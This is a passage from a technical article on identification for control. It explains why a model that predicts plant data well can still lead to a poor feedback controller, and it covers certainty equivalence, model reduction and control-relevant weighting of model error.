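# Identification for control and what it tells us about learned world models

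## Why a model that predicts well can be a poor basis for control

Identification for control is a branch of control theory that studies how to build a mathematical model of a system from measured data when the model will be used only to design a feedback controller. Researchers worked on it most intensively between about 1990 and 2005. They started from the fact that a model can reproduce the recorded behaviour of a system almost perfectly and still lead to a controller that performs badly, or even makes a stable system unstable. It is also possible for a model that looks absurd on paper to lead to a very good controller.

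Control engineers call the real system the plant. It may be a distillation column, an aircraft, or the mechanism that keeps a compact disc player's laser on track. A plant has an input u, which the controller sets, and an output y, which a sensor measures. A model is a mathematical description that gives y from u. For a linear plant, written G0, engineers usually state the model as a transfer function. For example, if a plant's output obeys dy/dt = −y + u and s stands for differentiation, then (s + 1)y = u, and the transfer function from u to y is 1/(s + 1). Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, turns the transfer function into a complex number. Its size is the factor by which the plant scales a sine wave of frequency ω, and its angle is the phase shift. Slow waves pass through 1/(s + 1) almost unchanged, while a wave at 10 radians per second shrinks to about a tenth of its size.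 The highest power of s in the denominator is the order of the model. For sampled data, s is replaced by z, which stands for a shift of one sample.

A feedback controller C acts on the difference between a reference r, the value that the output should have, and the measured output: u = C(r − y). If v stands for all disturbances and noise, so that y = G0u + v, then

y = [G0C/(1 + G0C)] r + [1/(1 + G0C)] v.

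The factor S = 1/(1 + G0C) is the sensitivity function. Feedback suppresses disturbances at frequencies where the size of S is below 1 and amplifies them where it is above 1. For the plant 1/(s + 1) under a plain gain C = K, the sensitivity to a constant disturbance is 1/(1 + K), so a gain of 100 leaves about one per cent of the disturbance. But feedback may also cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system, according to LTH's lecture slides *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020). A plant runs in closed loop when a feedback controller acts on it, and in open loop otherwise.

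### Fitting a model by its prediction errors

System identification is the estimation of a dynamical model from recorded inputs and outputs. Gevers (2005), in *Identification for Control*, a survey of the field by one of its founders, describes prediction-error identification as by far the most successful method. The user assumes that the data come from y(t) = G0u(t) + H0e(t), where e is white noise, a sequence of unpredictable shocks, and H0 shapes those shocks into the disturbance v. The user then picks a family of candidate models G(θ) and H(θ) with adjustable parameters θ. Every candidate yields a forecast of the next output from the data up to the previous sample:

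ŷ(t | t−1, θ) = H(θ)⁻¹G(θ) u(t) + [1 − H(θ)⁻¹] y(t).

In one of the simplest families this reduces to −a·y(t−1) + b·u(t−1), a weighted sum of the last output and the last input, with a and b as the parameters. The one-step prediction error ε(t, θ) is the measured output minus the forecast. The user may pass it through a prefilter D, which gives some frequencies more weight than others. The estimate θ̂ is then the parameter vector that minimises the mean square of the N filtered errors,

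V(θ) = (1/N) Σ [D ε(t, θ)]².

Unless the user builds the purpose of the model into D or into the experiment, nothing in this criterion refers to a controller.

As the number of data grows, θ̂ settles at a limit θ*. If the family contains the plant, the limit reproduces the plant exactly. For a finite record the method also gives an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent, and the models inside it form an uncertainty set. More often the family is too simple to contain the plant. The error at each frequency then has two parts:

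G0 − G(θ̂) = [G0 − G(θ*)] + [G(θ*) − G(θ̂)].

The first bracket is the bias error, which remains however long the experiment runs. Lennart Ljung, who worked out much of this theory in the 1980s, could describe it only implicitly, through an integral over frequency that θ* minimises. The second bracket is the variance error, which comes from noise and the finite length of the record and vanishes as data accumulate. For open-loop experiments, Ljung approximated its variance at frequency ω by (n/N)·Φv(ω)/Φu(ω), where n is the model order and Φv and Φu are the power of the disturbance and of the input at that frequency. The derivation lets n tend to infinity, and Gevers warns that the formula can mislead when the order is finite. In practice, the formula implies that an input with little power at some frequency leaves the model poorly determined there.

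Engineers often accept bias in a model on purpose, because a controller computed from a model is about as complex as the model. Gevers gives the example of a compact disc player in *Modelling, Identification and Control*. Detailed modelling of the player's two positioning loops would produce a model of about order 150, and a controller of that order would be practically useless. De Callafon, Van den Hof and Steinbuch fitted a 16th-order model with a criterion aimed at control, and it led to excellent performance. A model that is deliberately simpler than the plant is called a restricted-complexity model. Some error in such a model is unavoidable, so its usefulness for control depends on where the error lies.

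*Connecting identification and robust control*, the text of a 1991 plenary lecture by Gevers, includes a small calculation that shows how badly placed a model's error can be for control. The plant is stable and second-order, the model is first-order with two parameters, a and b, and the data contain no noise, so all the error is bias. The input is a single cosine wave. Two parameters are enough to match the amplitude and phase of one wave, so the model fits exactly at the input frequency. An input at 0.1 radians per second gave a = −0.80 and b = 0.22, while an input at 1 radian per second gave a = 2.86 and b = −0.33. For each model, Gevers computed the proportional gain that would bring the modelled loop to rest in the fewest samples, then applied that gain to the true plant.

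The outcome depends on the poles of the resulting loop, which are the roots of the denominator of its transfer function. A sampled system is stable when all its poles lie less than a distance 1 from the origin. The first controller put them at 0.92. The second put them at 1.03, so it destabilised a plant that had been stable without it. An attentive engineer would have distrusted the second model because it is itself unstable, but its prediction errors on the data were zero and so did not reveal the problem.

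### An absurd model that works and a plausible one that fails

A poor experiment may explain that failure, since a single wave gives very little information about a plant. But an example that Gevers took from the control theorist Robert Skelton uses no data, and so shows that the difficulty does not depend on the experiment. The plant is 1/(s + 1) and the model is 1/s. Under a constant input of 1, the plant's output rises and levels off at 1, whereas the model's output climbs for ever, so the model is useless for predicting where the plant ends up. Its error over a short horizon can still be small: with a sample every hundredth of a second, and the plant settled under a constant input, 1/s forecasts the next output with an error of only one per cent.

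Under feedback with a static gain, u = K(r − y), the plant becomes K/(s + 1 + K) and the model becomes K/(s + K). The table gives their responses when the reference jumps from 0 to 1. The time constant is the time the output takes to cover 63 per cent of the distance to its final value.

| Gain | Plant under feedback | Model under feedback |
|---|---|---|
| K = 1 | 1/(s + 2): settles at 0.50, time constant 0.50 s | 1/(s + 1): settles at 1.00, time constant 1.00 s |
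| K = 100 | 100/(s + 101): settles at 0.990, time constant 0.0099 s | 100/(s + 100): settles at 1.000, time constant 0.0100 s |

The gap between the two responses grows towards 1/(1 + K) and never exceeds it. That is half of the full step at K = 1 and less than one per cent at K = 100. An identity in Gevers explains why. Write Ĝ for the model, S0 for the sensitivity function with the plant in the loop and Ŝ for the one with the model in the loop. Then

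G0C/(1 + G0C) − ĜC/(1 + ĜC) = (G0 − Ĝ) · C · S0 · Ŝ.

The difference between the actual closed loop and the one the model predicts is the model error multiplied by the controller and by both sensitivities. Here the model error is −1/(s(s + 1)), which is infinite at zero frequency. But Ŝ = s/(s + K) is zero there, and the product is −K/((s + K)(s + 1 + K)), which is small at all frequencies when K is large. Strong feedback suppresses the slow behaviour that the model gets wrong, and at high frequencies the plant and the model agree.

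The same model, 1/s, can mislead when it is used for a different purpose. At K = 1 it predicts perfect tracking, but the plant's output reaches only half the target. The result is worse without feedback. An integrator keeps its value when the input is zero, so a designer who relied on the model to hold the output at 1 would set the input to zero, and the plant's output would fall back to zero. A less obvious problem arises when the tolerance is tight. With 1/s in the loop, every positive gain removes the steady error, so K = 100 appears to meet a tolerance of 0.1 per cent. The real loop has an error of one per cent at that gain and would need K = 999 to meet the tolerance.

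Skelton, in *Sensitivity, Optimal Scaling, and Minimum Roundoff Errors in Flexible Structure Models*, explicitly declines to recommend high gain in general, and pairs the example with its reverse, in which a tiny modelling error ruins the closed loop. Gevers gives a numerical example of the reverse case. The plant is 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)), which is the earlier plant with a small extra lag such as an actuator might add, and the model is 1/(s + 1). Their open-loop step responses never differ by more than 0.08 on a final value of 1. Under a gain of 100, the model predicts a smooth rise within a few hundredths of a second, but the plant overshoots its final value by about 58 per cent and rings at about five cycles a second. Near that frequency the sensitivity function has a size of about 3, so the loop amplifies disturbances it should suppress. Skelton's rule of thumb for a neglected lag of ε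 seconds is that the simpler model remains a useful guide for gains well below 1/(4ε), which is 2.5 here.

A feedback loop can become unstable if the plant has two lags that the model neglects. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?*, a software tutorial, works through such a case from a textbook by Åström and Murray. The plant 100/(s + 1) and a version of it with two extra lags of 0.025 seconds have step responses that would be hard to tell apart in a noisy experiment, yet only the first is stable under unit feedback. The plant 100/(s − 1) is unstable by itself, but under the same feedback it behaves almost exactly like 100/(s + 1). The nu-gap, a distance from 0 to 1 for comparing systems under feedback, is 0.89 between 100/(s + 1) and the version with extra lags, but 0.02 between 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1). Lowering the feedback gain to 0.2 makes the loop with the extra lags stable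 again.

Skelton concluded that one can judge a model and its controller only as a pair. A steel plate can be modeled as a rigid body as long as the forces on it are small, but large forces bend it and the rigid model fails. Since the controller determines which forces act, it also determines whether the model is valid. Designers usually start with a model and derive the controller from it, but the right model depends on the controller, so the problem is circular.

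### Five loops, of which one counts

Gevers makes the circle explicit by separating five feedback loops that a project of this kind involves.

| Loop | System in the loop | Controller in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | the plant G0 | the present controller, during data collection |
| Identified | the model Ĝ | the present controller |
| Designed | the model Ĝ | the new controller, computed from Ĝ |
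| Achieved | the plant G0 | the new controller |
| Optimal | the plant G0 | the best controller for G0, which nobody can compute without knowing G0 |

Identification makes the identified loop resemble the experimental loop, and control design then makes the designed loop perform well. But the new controller will operate in the achieved loop, and only performance there matters in practice. The loss due to imperfect modelling is J in the achieved loop minus J in the optimal loop, where J is the quantity the controller should keep low.

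The plant with the small extra lag shows how a model can predict well and still be a poor basis for control. Suppose the plant runs under a gain of 1 while the engineer collects data and settles on the model 1/(s + 1). The experimental and identified loops both settle at 0.5 after a unit step, and their responses never differ by more than 0.07, so the engineer has good reason to accept the model. The engineer then raises the gain to 100. The designed loop is fast and smooth, but the achieved loop overshoots by 58 per cent. The data were sound and the model matched them reasonably well, but changing the controller changed the frequencies at which the model had to be right.

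If the present controller were the same as the new one, or close to it, a good match between the experimental and identified loops would imply a good match between the achieved and designed loops. Gevers infers that it helps to experiment under conditions close to those in which the new controller will operate. Nobody can match those conditions exactly in advance, because the new controller can only be designed once the model is available.

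### How the question arose

Until about 1960, engineers designed most controllers with graphical methods. Kalman's state-space theory then based the design on an explicit model, and from 1965 engineers used identification to obtain such models for plants that physics alone could not describe well enough. For the next 25 years, identification and control design remained separate. One person or program identified the best model available, and the designer then treated it as if it were the plant, a practice known as certainty equivalence. Two early approaches tried to combine the steps. Dual control treats estimation and control as a single optimisation problem, which proved computationally intractable even in the simplest cases. Adaptive control updates the parameters while the controller runs, but this changes the controller at every sample, which makes the closed loop nonlinear and its stability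 extremely hard to analyse. Gevers points out that both approaches also assumed the plant's structure was known, which severely limited their use.

Robust control, which developed in the 1980s, dropped certainty equivalence and sought controllers that work for every model in an uncertainty set. These sets came from prior assumptions rather than data, and Gevers calls them "God-given". Identification offered little to replace them because it lacked a usable bound on the bias error, and its ellipsoids of parameters did not fit design tools that expected error bounds at each frequency. The two communities began to notice each other only around 1990. Gevers later described his 1991 plenary lecture as more a research agenda than a presentation of solutions. In 2003 Håkan Hjalmarsson estimated that about 1,500 papers on identification for control had appeared since that lecture. The papers dealt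 mainly with the bias of simple models in the first half of the 1990s, and later with uncertainty sets and the experiments that shape them.

Machine learning has since encountered the same gap. *World Models* (2026), a recent survey, defines a world model as a learned representation of an environment's dynamics that supports prediction, simulation and decision-making. It is usually a neural network. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "objective mismatch" for the gap between the model's training loss, typically one-step prediction error, and its performance when used for control. Decision-aware model learning methods train the model by its effect on decisions, instead of by prediction accuracy alone. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023)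 sorts these methods into four families.

Control theorists have given four main answers to this problem. The first is to identify the plant as completely as the data allow and simplify the model only afterwards. The second is to fit a simple model directly to the control task, so that its unavoidable bias falls where it does little harm. The third is to judge a model by a distance that reflects behaviour under feedback, and to design the experiment so that one controller will provably work for every plant consistent with the data. The fourth and most radical is to tune the controller directly from data, without a model.

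## The view that the system should be identified fully before anything is simplified

Many specialists in system identification respond to misleading models by asking for better ones. They hold that engineers should estimate the whole plant as well as the data allow and simplify only afterwards. A controller computed from an exact description of the plant is the best that the design method can produce, and the same description can be used for simulation, fault detection and any later controller. Take the plant with the small extra lag, 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)). A designer with the full second-order model would have foreseen the 58 per cent overshoot at a gain of 100. The designer could also have used it to find that a gain of 5 keeps the overshoot to about 4 per cent but leaves a steady error of one sixth.

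### The statistical argument

The case rests on maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the parameters under which the recorded data would have been most probable. Prediction-error identification is equivalent to maximum likelihood when the noise is Gaussian and the noise model is right. Such methods are judged against the Cramér–Rao inequality, which Ljung's *Perspectives on System Identification* places among the field's core results. It states that no unbiased estimator can have a covariance matrix smaller than the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to changes in the parameters. If the model family contains the plant, maximum likelihood reaches this bound as the data accumulate, a property called asymptotic efficiency.

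Maximum likelihood is also invariant. If θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, then f(θ̂) is the maximum-likelihood estimate of f(θ), whatever the function f. The function might return the plant's static gain, its best first-order approximation, or the optimal controller. For smooth functions the accuracy carries over too, since

Cov f(θ̂) ≈ f′(θ) · Cov θ̂ · f′(θ)ᵀ,

so an efficient estimate of the plant yields an efficient estimate of the controller. Hjalmarsson (2009), in *System Identification of Complex and Structured Systems*, reads invariance as a separation principle: model as well as possible first, then use that model for all further computations. Hjalmarsson's earlier survey, *From experiment design to closed-loop control* (2005), discusses the principle at length.

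The advice to identify the full system first holds even when a control task depends on only a few combinations of the plant's parameters, where a small model looks most natural. In one of Hjalmarsson's examples, with a system of order 20, about four directions in the parameter space dominate the effect on performance. It is still better to estimate all the parameters and then project the estimate onto the important directions. Hjalmarsson warns that fitting only as many parameters as there are important directions can make the estimate more variable. The exception is an experiment that excites so little of the plant that the data could not separate more parameters anyway.

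The uncertainty of a full-order model is also easier to state. Its error is almost all variance, so the confidence ellipsoid around the estimate contains the plant with the stated probability. If the model is too simple, an ellipsoid computed in the same way surrounds the best simple model instead of the plant, because the plant lies outside the model family.

Invariance concerns the quality of an estimate but doesn't account for the consequences of a wrong one, which matter for control. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the best controller is still a single guess, and with a short data record that guess may destabilise the plant.

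### Fit, validate, reduce

In practice the engineer starts with a generous model order. A common choice is the ARX model,

y(t) + a₁y(t−1) + … + aₙy(t−n) = b₁u(t−1) + … + bₙu(t−n) + e(t),

in which the forecast is linear in the parameters. The squared error then has a single minimum, which ordinary least squares finds. With n large enough, such a model can approximate any linear plant. Most other model types need a numerical search that may stop at a local minimum.

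The engineer next validates the model on a fresh record, because a flexible model always fits its own data well. Ljung gives Akaike's rule for how much worse the fit should get. With d parameters and N samples, the expected squared error on new data is (1 + d/N)/(1 − d/N) times the error on the old. For 50 parameters and 1,000 samples, the error should rise by about 11 per cent, and a much larger rise is a sign that something else is wrong. The engineer also checks whether the prediction errors correlate with the input. They will if the model lacks some of the dynamics, because the errors then contain the term (G0 − Ĝ)u.

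Only now does the engineer simplify, by looking for the low-order model G(η) that minimises

∫ |Ĝ(ω) − G(ω, η)|² W(ω) dω,

where Ĝ is the high-order estimate and W is a weight. The choice of W decides what the small model will be good for. Bo Wahlberg proposed a statistical choice in 1989. Since the variance of a high-order estimate is roughly proportional to Φv/Φu, the choice W = Φu/Φv gives each frequency a weight in inverse proportion to its variance. Wahlberg called this the asymptotic maximum-likelihood approach. For long records and high initial orders, and if the low-order family contains the plant, the detour costs nothing in accuracy compared with fitting the small model by maximum likelihood directly.

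For control, a different weight makes more sense. The difference between two closed loops equals the model error multiplied by the controller and both sensitivity functions, so the natural choice is W = |C·S·Sη|², with S computed from the high-order model in place of the plant and Sη from the reduced model. Because C is designed from the reduced model, the weight depends on the result of the reduction. The engineer can therefore alternate between reduction and controller design on a computer, as often as necessary, without new experiments on the plant. However, the weight cannot supply information missing from the data. At frequencies where the input had little power, the high-order model is largely noise, and a large W there would only make the reduced model reproduce that noise.

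Ljung considers linear model reduction a much underused tool in identification. In a plenary lecture with the same title as the 2009 paper, Hjalmarsson (2009) advised against choosing too low an order and recommended reduction instead, citing Zhu's ASYM method as an example. Zhu and Backx had proposed starting from a high-order ARX model and reducing it in 1993. Research on reduction continues with *Data-Driven Regularized Time-Limited h2 Model Reduction from Noisy Impulse Responses* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2026), which treats reduction from noisy data.

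### Does the large model bring its noise along?

One objection is that the high-order estimate is noisy and the reduced model will inherit the noise. Ljung's own account of the bias–variance trade-off seems to support this objection. The mean square error is the squared bias plus the variance, and variance grows with the model's flexibility, so the best compromise usually has some bias. Ljung concludes that "we should thus not strive for the truth, but for reasonable approximations."

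Fredrik Tjärnström and Ljung showed that the worry is misplaced, at least under certain conditions. In *L2 model reduction and variance reduction* (2002), they found that reducing a high-order model always worked better than fitting a low-order model directly to the data when the low-order model was a finite-impulse-response model, which is a weighted sum of past inputs. Tjärnström, in *Variance Aspects of L2-Model Reduction When Undermodeling*, extended the result to output-error models, which are general linear transfer functions with white noise added to the output. The parameters obtained by reduction have asymptotic covariance Pr ≤ Pd in the matrix sense, where Pd is the asymptotic covariance of the directly fitted parameters.

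The direct estimate varies more because the fit has to treat the dynamics missing from its model as noise. When the model is too simple, its prediction error is (G0 − G)u + e. The first term depends on the particular random input the experimenter applied, so it scatters the estimate just as e does and adds a term to Pd that grows with the squared bias. The high-order model explains this part of the data, and the reduction then uses the input's spectrum instead of one random realisation.

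Tjärnström checked the theorem by simulating a fourth-order plant 250 times, with 250 samples per run and white input and noise of equal power. The table gives the largest eigenvalue of the parameter covariance matrix, which is the variance in the worst-determined direction.

| Order of the small model | Fitted directly | Reduced from the fourth-order model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.643 | 0.971 |
| 2 | 1.866 | 1.696 |
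| 3 | 241.0 | 176.8 |

The first-order model has by far the largest bias, and identifying a full model first and then reducing it cuts the first-order model's scatter by almost two thirds. Fitting the small model directly converges to the same result, so both methods have the same bias in the limit. This resolves the apparent conflict with Ljung's trade-off, because an engineer can accept the bias of a simple model but introduce it at the reduction stage, which gives less variance.

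The conditions are fairly strict. The high-order family must contain the plant, the noise must be white and independent of the input (which excludes data collected under feedback), and the reduction must use the input's true spectrum as its weight. For finite-impulse-response models, replacing the true spectrum with one computed from the recorded input makes the two estimates identical, so in that case the whole gain comes from knowing how the input was generated. Someone working from old plant records, unlike an experimenter who designed the input, does not know this. The theorem is also about the scatter of parameters, not directly about how a controller will perform.

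### How model error turns into control cost

A more recent theorem does deal with performance. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied the standard problem in which a plant with state x follows

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

where w is Gaussian white noise, and the controller should minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu. This is the linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR. The designer has estimates of A and B, each within ε of the truth, and treats them as exact. If J* is the lowest achievable cost and Ĵ the cost of the resulting controller on the real plant, then

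Ĵ − J* ≤ c·ε²

for small enough ε, with a constant c that depends on the plant and the cost matrices.

A plant with a single state illustrates how the loss from a model error grows roughly with the square of that error. Let x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), with unit noise variance and Q = R = 1. The best controller is u = −0.618x, which has a cost of 1.618. An engineer who estimates the coefficient of x as 1.1 instead of 1 arrives at u = −0.703x, which raises the cost by 1.3 per cent. An estimate of 1.01, with a tenth of the error, raises the cost by only 0.013 per cent, a hundredth as much.

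The proof follows the error through the design. LQR design solves a matrix equation, the Riccati equation, for a matrix P and computes the gain K from it. Mania and colleagues bound the change in P by a multiple of ε, and from that the change in K. The last step is an exact formula for any stabilising gain K:

J(K) − J* = tr[ Σ(K) (K − K*)ᵀ (R + BᵀPB) (K − K*) ],

where K* is the optimal gain and Σ(K) the covariance of the state under K. The gain error enters twice, hence the square. Put less formally, cost is flat near its minimum, so small mistakes in the gain are nearly free.

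The theorem requires that Q and R be positive definite and known to the designer, and that some feedback gain can stabilise the plant. One version of the bound also requires that the inputs can steer the state anywhere. A companion result covers noisy sensors that measure only part of the state. The most important condition is that ε be small, and how small depends on the plant. For example, if x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) with a tiny b, an estimate of b = 0 has very little error, but no feedback gain can stabilise that model. An earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues, which explicitly allows for model error, tolerates much larger errors but has a weaker guarantee, with a loss proportional to ε. The bounds therefore favour treating the model as the truth when data are plentiful and using the robust design when they are scarce.

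Later work has sharpened both halves of that comparison. Parameter errors typically shrink as 1/√N with the number N of experiments, so the quadratic bound makes the excess cost shrink as 1/N. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Task-Optimal Exploration in Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that certainty equivalence is optimal, up to constant factors, for each individual plant and task. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, write the optimal rate as

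(1/N) · tr(H · F⁻¹),

where F is the Fisher information matrix and H the second derivative of the control cost with respect to errors in the parameters. The formula is the bias-free theory of identification for control in one line: uncertainty matters in proportion to how much the controller's cost responds to it.

Fujinami and colleagues also proved a 1/N rate for a robust controller, one that minimises the worst-case loss over an ellipsoid of plausible plants. The slower rate in earlier work was therefore at least partly a weakness of the analysis. The robust bound is still larger, since it replaces the trace with the number of parameters times the norm of the same matrix, but it can hold after far fewer experiments. For certainty equivalence, the number of experiments that suffices grows with the tenth power of the norm of P. For the robust controller, it grows with the fourth power or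 with a measure of how hard the plant is to stabilise robustly, whichever is larger. Fewer experiments may be enough in either case, so these numbers may exaggerate the difference. The same paper shows that domain randomisation, which minimises the average cost over a set of plausible plants, also attains the optimal rate. It cites 2024 work by Wagenmaker and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues that extends the certainty-equivalence results to smooth nonlinear systems.

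This strongly supports identifying the plant fully, but gives less support to simplifying it afterwards. The estimated A and B have the same dimensions as the true ones, and the 1/N rate requires the error to shrink to zero as data accumulate, which does not happen in a restricted-complexity model.

### Simplify the model or the controller?

An engineer with a good high-order model who needs a low-order controller has two options. One is to reduce the model and design from the result. The other is to design a high-order controller from the full model and then reduce the controller. For the second option there is an identity like the one for model error. If Cr is the reduced controller and G the full model, then

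GC/(1 + GC) − GCr/(1 + GCr) = G · (C − Cr) · S · Sr,

where S and Sr are the sensitivities under C and Cr. By this stage G, C and S are all known, and Sr should be close to S, so the designer can choose a good weight at once. Someone who reduces the model first needs a weight containing a controller that does not exist yet. That is the main argument for simplifying as late as possible. Against it, the designer has to compute a controller of full order, which can be numerically demanding, and ends up without a small model for other uses.

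The two routes sometimes lead to the same controller. For the plant 1/((s + 1)(0.1s + 1)), the controller 10(s + 1)(0.1s + 1)/(s(0.01s + 1)) gives a fast response without overshoot. Dropping the factor (0.1s + 1)/(0.01s + 1), which is close to 1 at low frequencies, leaves 10(s + 1)/s. A designer who instead reduced the model to 1/(s + 1) and aimed for the closed loop 10/(s + 10) would get the same controller. On the full model, this controller overshoots by 16 per cent, and halving its gain reduces the overshoot to about 4 per cent. The designer can find this out by either route, provided the full model is still available.

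This choice arises in practice for large process plants. In 1998, Bendotti, Codrons, Falinower and Gevers compared open-loop and closed-loop methods of obtaining low-order models of a pressurised-water nuclear plant. In a 1999 follow-up study, Codrons and others compared model reduction with controller reduction on such a plant.

### What a full model costs

Completeness has a price in data, and Hjalmarsson, though a defender of the separation principle, states it most clearly. For output-error models identified without feedback, long records obey

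(1/2π) ∫ N Φu(ω) Var Ĝ(ω) dω = n·λ,

where N is now the number of samples, n the number of parameters and λ the noise variance. With a fixed amount of input energy, an experimenter who lowers the variance at some frequencies must accept more at others. To keep the variance below δ everywhere, the total input energy must be at least nλ/δ. Suppose that input and noise both have unit power and that δ is 0.01. A 16th-order model, with about 32 parameters, then needs at least 3,200 samples, and a model of order 150, with about 300 parameters, needs 30,000. Those are the two orders that came up for the compact disc player. Longer experiments disturb production and take up engineers' time, and Hjalmarsson cites an estimate that modelling already accounts for three quarters of the cost of advanced control projects.

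An experiment that excites only the dynamics that matter avoids much of this effort, but it gives up on identifying the plant fully. Recent theory supports that compromise. Wagenmaker and colleagues, whose work supplies the best argument for certainty equivalence, also prove that exploration guided by the task beats exploration that ignores it on several LQR problems. A designer can therefore treat the estimate as the truth and still collect the data for one particular purpose.

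More data cannot help if the plant lies outside the model family. A flexible beam or a long heat exchanger obeys partial differential equations and has no finite order, though a high enough order may come close. Nonlinearity is harder to deal with. Ljung reports an example by Martin Enqvist in which the system is the static relation y = u + 0.01u³. For a certain bounded, non-Gaussian input, the best-fitting linear model is dynamic and has a very high gain at low frequencies, whereas ignoring the small cubic term gives a gain of about 1. An output-error method will converge to this dynamic model as the record grows. A fresh record with the same kind of input would not expose the problem, because the model is the best linear description for that input. A later reduction step would measure the reduced model's distance from the identified model instead of from the plant, and no choice of weight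 would reveal the mistake.

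## The view that a simple model should be fitted to the control task

An engineer who cannot avoid bias can still influence which frequencies it affects. Gevers, Robert Bitmead, Ruud Schrama and Paul Van den Hof started from this idea in the early 1990s. They advised fitting a simple model straight away, and choosing the input, the prefilter and the noise model so that the error falls at frequencies where the new controller can tolerate it. In *An iterative scheme for identification and control design based on coprime factorizations* (1992), Schrama and Van den Hof described the aim as finding a nominal model whose controller achieves high performance on the plant. Daniel Rivera, a chemical engineer, had taken a similar position earlier. In *Modeling Requirements for Process Control* (1987), he pointed out that some characteristics of a model are irrelevant to control design, and expected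 that engineers who considered the control task while modelling would get simpler and more effective controllers.

The approach can save a lot of data. For the compact disc player, Gevers reports that the 16th-order model came from 2,000 samples recorded in closed loop, while the estimate of the full frequency response used 409,600.

### Where a simple model puts its error

Take an open-loop experiment and a noise model H that the user has fixed in advance. Substituting y = G0u + v into the one-step forecast gives the filtered prediction error

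D ε = (D/H) · [(G0 − G(θ)) u + v].

For a long record, the mean square of this signal approaches its expected value. Parseval's theorem, which equates the average power of a signal with the integral of its spectrum, turns that value into an integral over frequency. Without feedback the input does not depend on the disturbance, so the cross term between them averages to zero and

V(θ) = (1/2π) ∫ [ |G0 − G(θ)|² Φu + Φv ] · |D|²/|H|² dω.

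The term with Φv does not contain θ. The limiting model therefore minimises

∫ |G0 − G(θ)|² · Φu |D|²/|H|² dω,

which is the bias integral. It describes a compromise: the model fits well where the weight Φu|D|²/|H|² is large and badly where the weight is small. Gevers stresses that the actual noise has no effect on this limit, although the noise model that the user assumed does.

Two of the three ways an engineer can change the weight are to change the input and to prefilter the data. Doubling the input's amplitude at some frequency multiplies the weight there by four, and so does a prefilter with a gain of 2. Ljung points out in *Identification, Model Validation and Control* that these two choices have the same effect on bias but different effects on variance. A stronger input brings new information about the plant, while a filter amplifies signal and noise alike. If the engineer wants an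 overall weighting W, has limited input power and cares about both bias and variance, Ljung's solution is an open-loop experiment with input power proportional to √(WΦv) and a squared prefilter gain proportional to √(W/Φv).

The noise model is easy to overlook because many users never choose it consciously. In an ARX model, H is 1/A, where A = 1 + a₁z⁻¹ + … + aₙz⁻ⁿ is also the denominator of the plant model, so the weight contains |A|². For a plant with a single pole at 0.9, |A|² rises from 0.01 at zero frequency to 3.61 at the highest frequency the sampling can represent, a factor of 361. *Design variables for bias distribution in transfer function estimation* (Wahlberg and Ljung, 1986) showed that ordinary least squares tends to emphasise high frequencies in this way, and that a prefilter can counteract it. The sampling interval and the prediction horizon also affect the weighting, which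 matters in predictive control.

### Why accuracy matters most near crossover

The bias integral tells the engineer how to place the error but not where to place it. For that, let the plant and the model run under the same controller C with the same reference, and write ŷ and û for the output and input in the model's loop. Since ŷ = Ĝû and u − û = −C(y − ŷ),

y − ŷ = (y − Ĝu) + Ĝ(u − û) = (y − Ĝu) − ĜC(y − ŷ),

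and therefore

y − ŷ = Ŝ · (y − Ĝu).

The left side is the difference between the achieved and the designed loop. The right side is the model's error in predicting the plant's output from the plant's input, filtered by the designed sensitivity function. Gevers describes this as an apparently perfect match between control error and identification error. Without disturbances, y − Ĝu equals (G0 − Ĝ)u and u equals CS0r, so the difference is (G0 − Ĝ)·C·S0·Ŝ·r. The same identity explained why the model 1/s works under high gain.

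The identity is easier to interpret with the relative error of the model. Let T̂ = ĜCŜ be the transfer function from reference to output in the designed loop. Then

y − ŷ = [(G0 − Ĝ)/Ĝ] · S0 · T̂ · r.

At low frequencies, strong feedback makes S0 small. At high frequencies, the plant and controller have little gain, so T̂ is small. Both factors are large only around the crossover frequency, where the loop gain |G0C| passes through 1. Suppose the loop gain is 1/s, which has its crossover at 1 radian per second. The product S0T̂ then has a magnitude of about 0.5 at crossover and 0.01 at frequencies a hundred times lower or higher. A relative model error of 10 per cent changes the response by about 5 per cent at crossover and 0.1 per cent at the other two frequencies. In a poorly damped loop, both factors exceed 1 near crossover, so model accuracy matters even more there.

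An example with two frequencies shows what the right weighting achieves. The plant has a gain of 1 at a low frequency and 0.2 near crossover. Phase plays no part in the example, and the engineer insists on a model that is a single constant g. Weighted least squares gives

g = (w₁ · 1 + w₂ · 0.2)/(w₁ + w₂).

With equal weights, g is 0.6, which is wrong by 0.4 at both frequencies. Now suppose that feedback will reduce the sensitivity to 0.1 at the low frequency and leave it at about 1 near crossover. If we use the squares of these values as weights, 0.01 and 1, g becomes 0.21/1.01, or about 0.21.

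To get a loop gain of 1 at the intended crossover, the engineer gives the controller a gain of 1/g there. With the equal-weight model, the controller gain is 1.67 and the real loop gain is only 0.33, so the loop crosses over at too low a frequency and responds more slowly than planned. With the control-weighted model, the controller gain is 4.8 and the real loop gain is 0.96. This model's low-frequency gain is too small by a factor of nearly five, but this does little harm because the real loop has more gain at low frequencies than the engineer expected, and so follows slow references better.

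### Rivera's prefilters

Rivera, Pollard and García (1992), in *Control-relevant prefiltering*, turned this reasoning into a recipe that an engineer can apply to plant data. Álvarez, Guzmán and colleagues (2012), in *Perspectives on Control-Relevant Identification Through the Use of Interactive Tools*, give the derivation and built teaching software around it. Let d be a disturbance at the plant's output and m the relative model error (G0 − Ĝ)/Ĝ. The tracking error in the achieved loop is

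Ŝ(r − d)/(1 + T̂m) ≈ Ŝ(1 − T̂m)(r − d),

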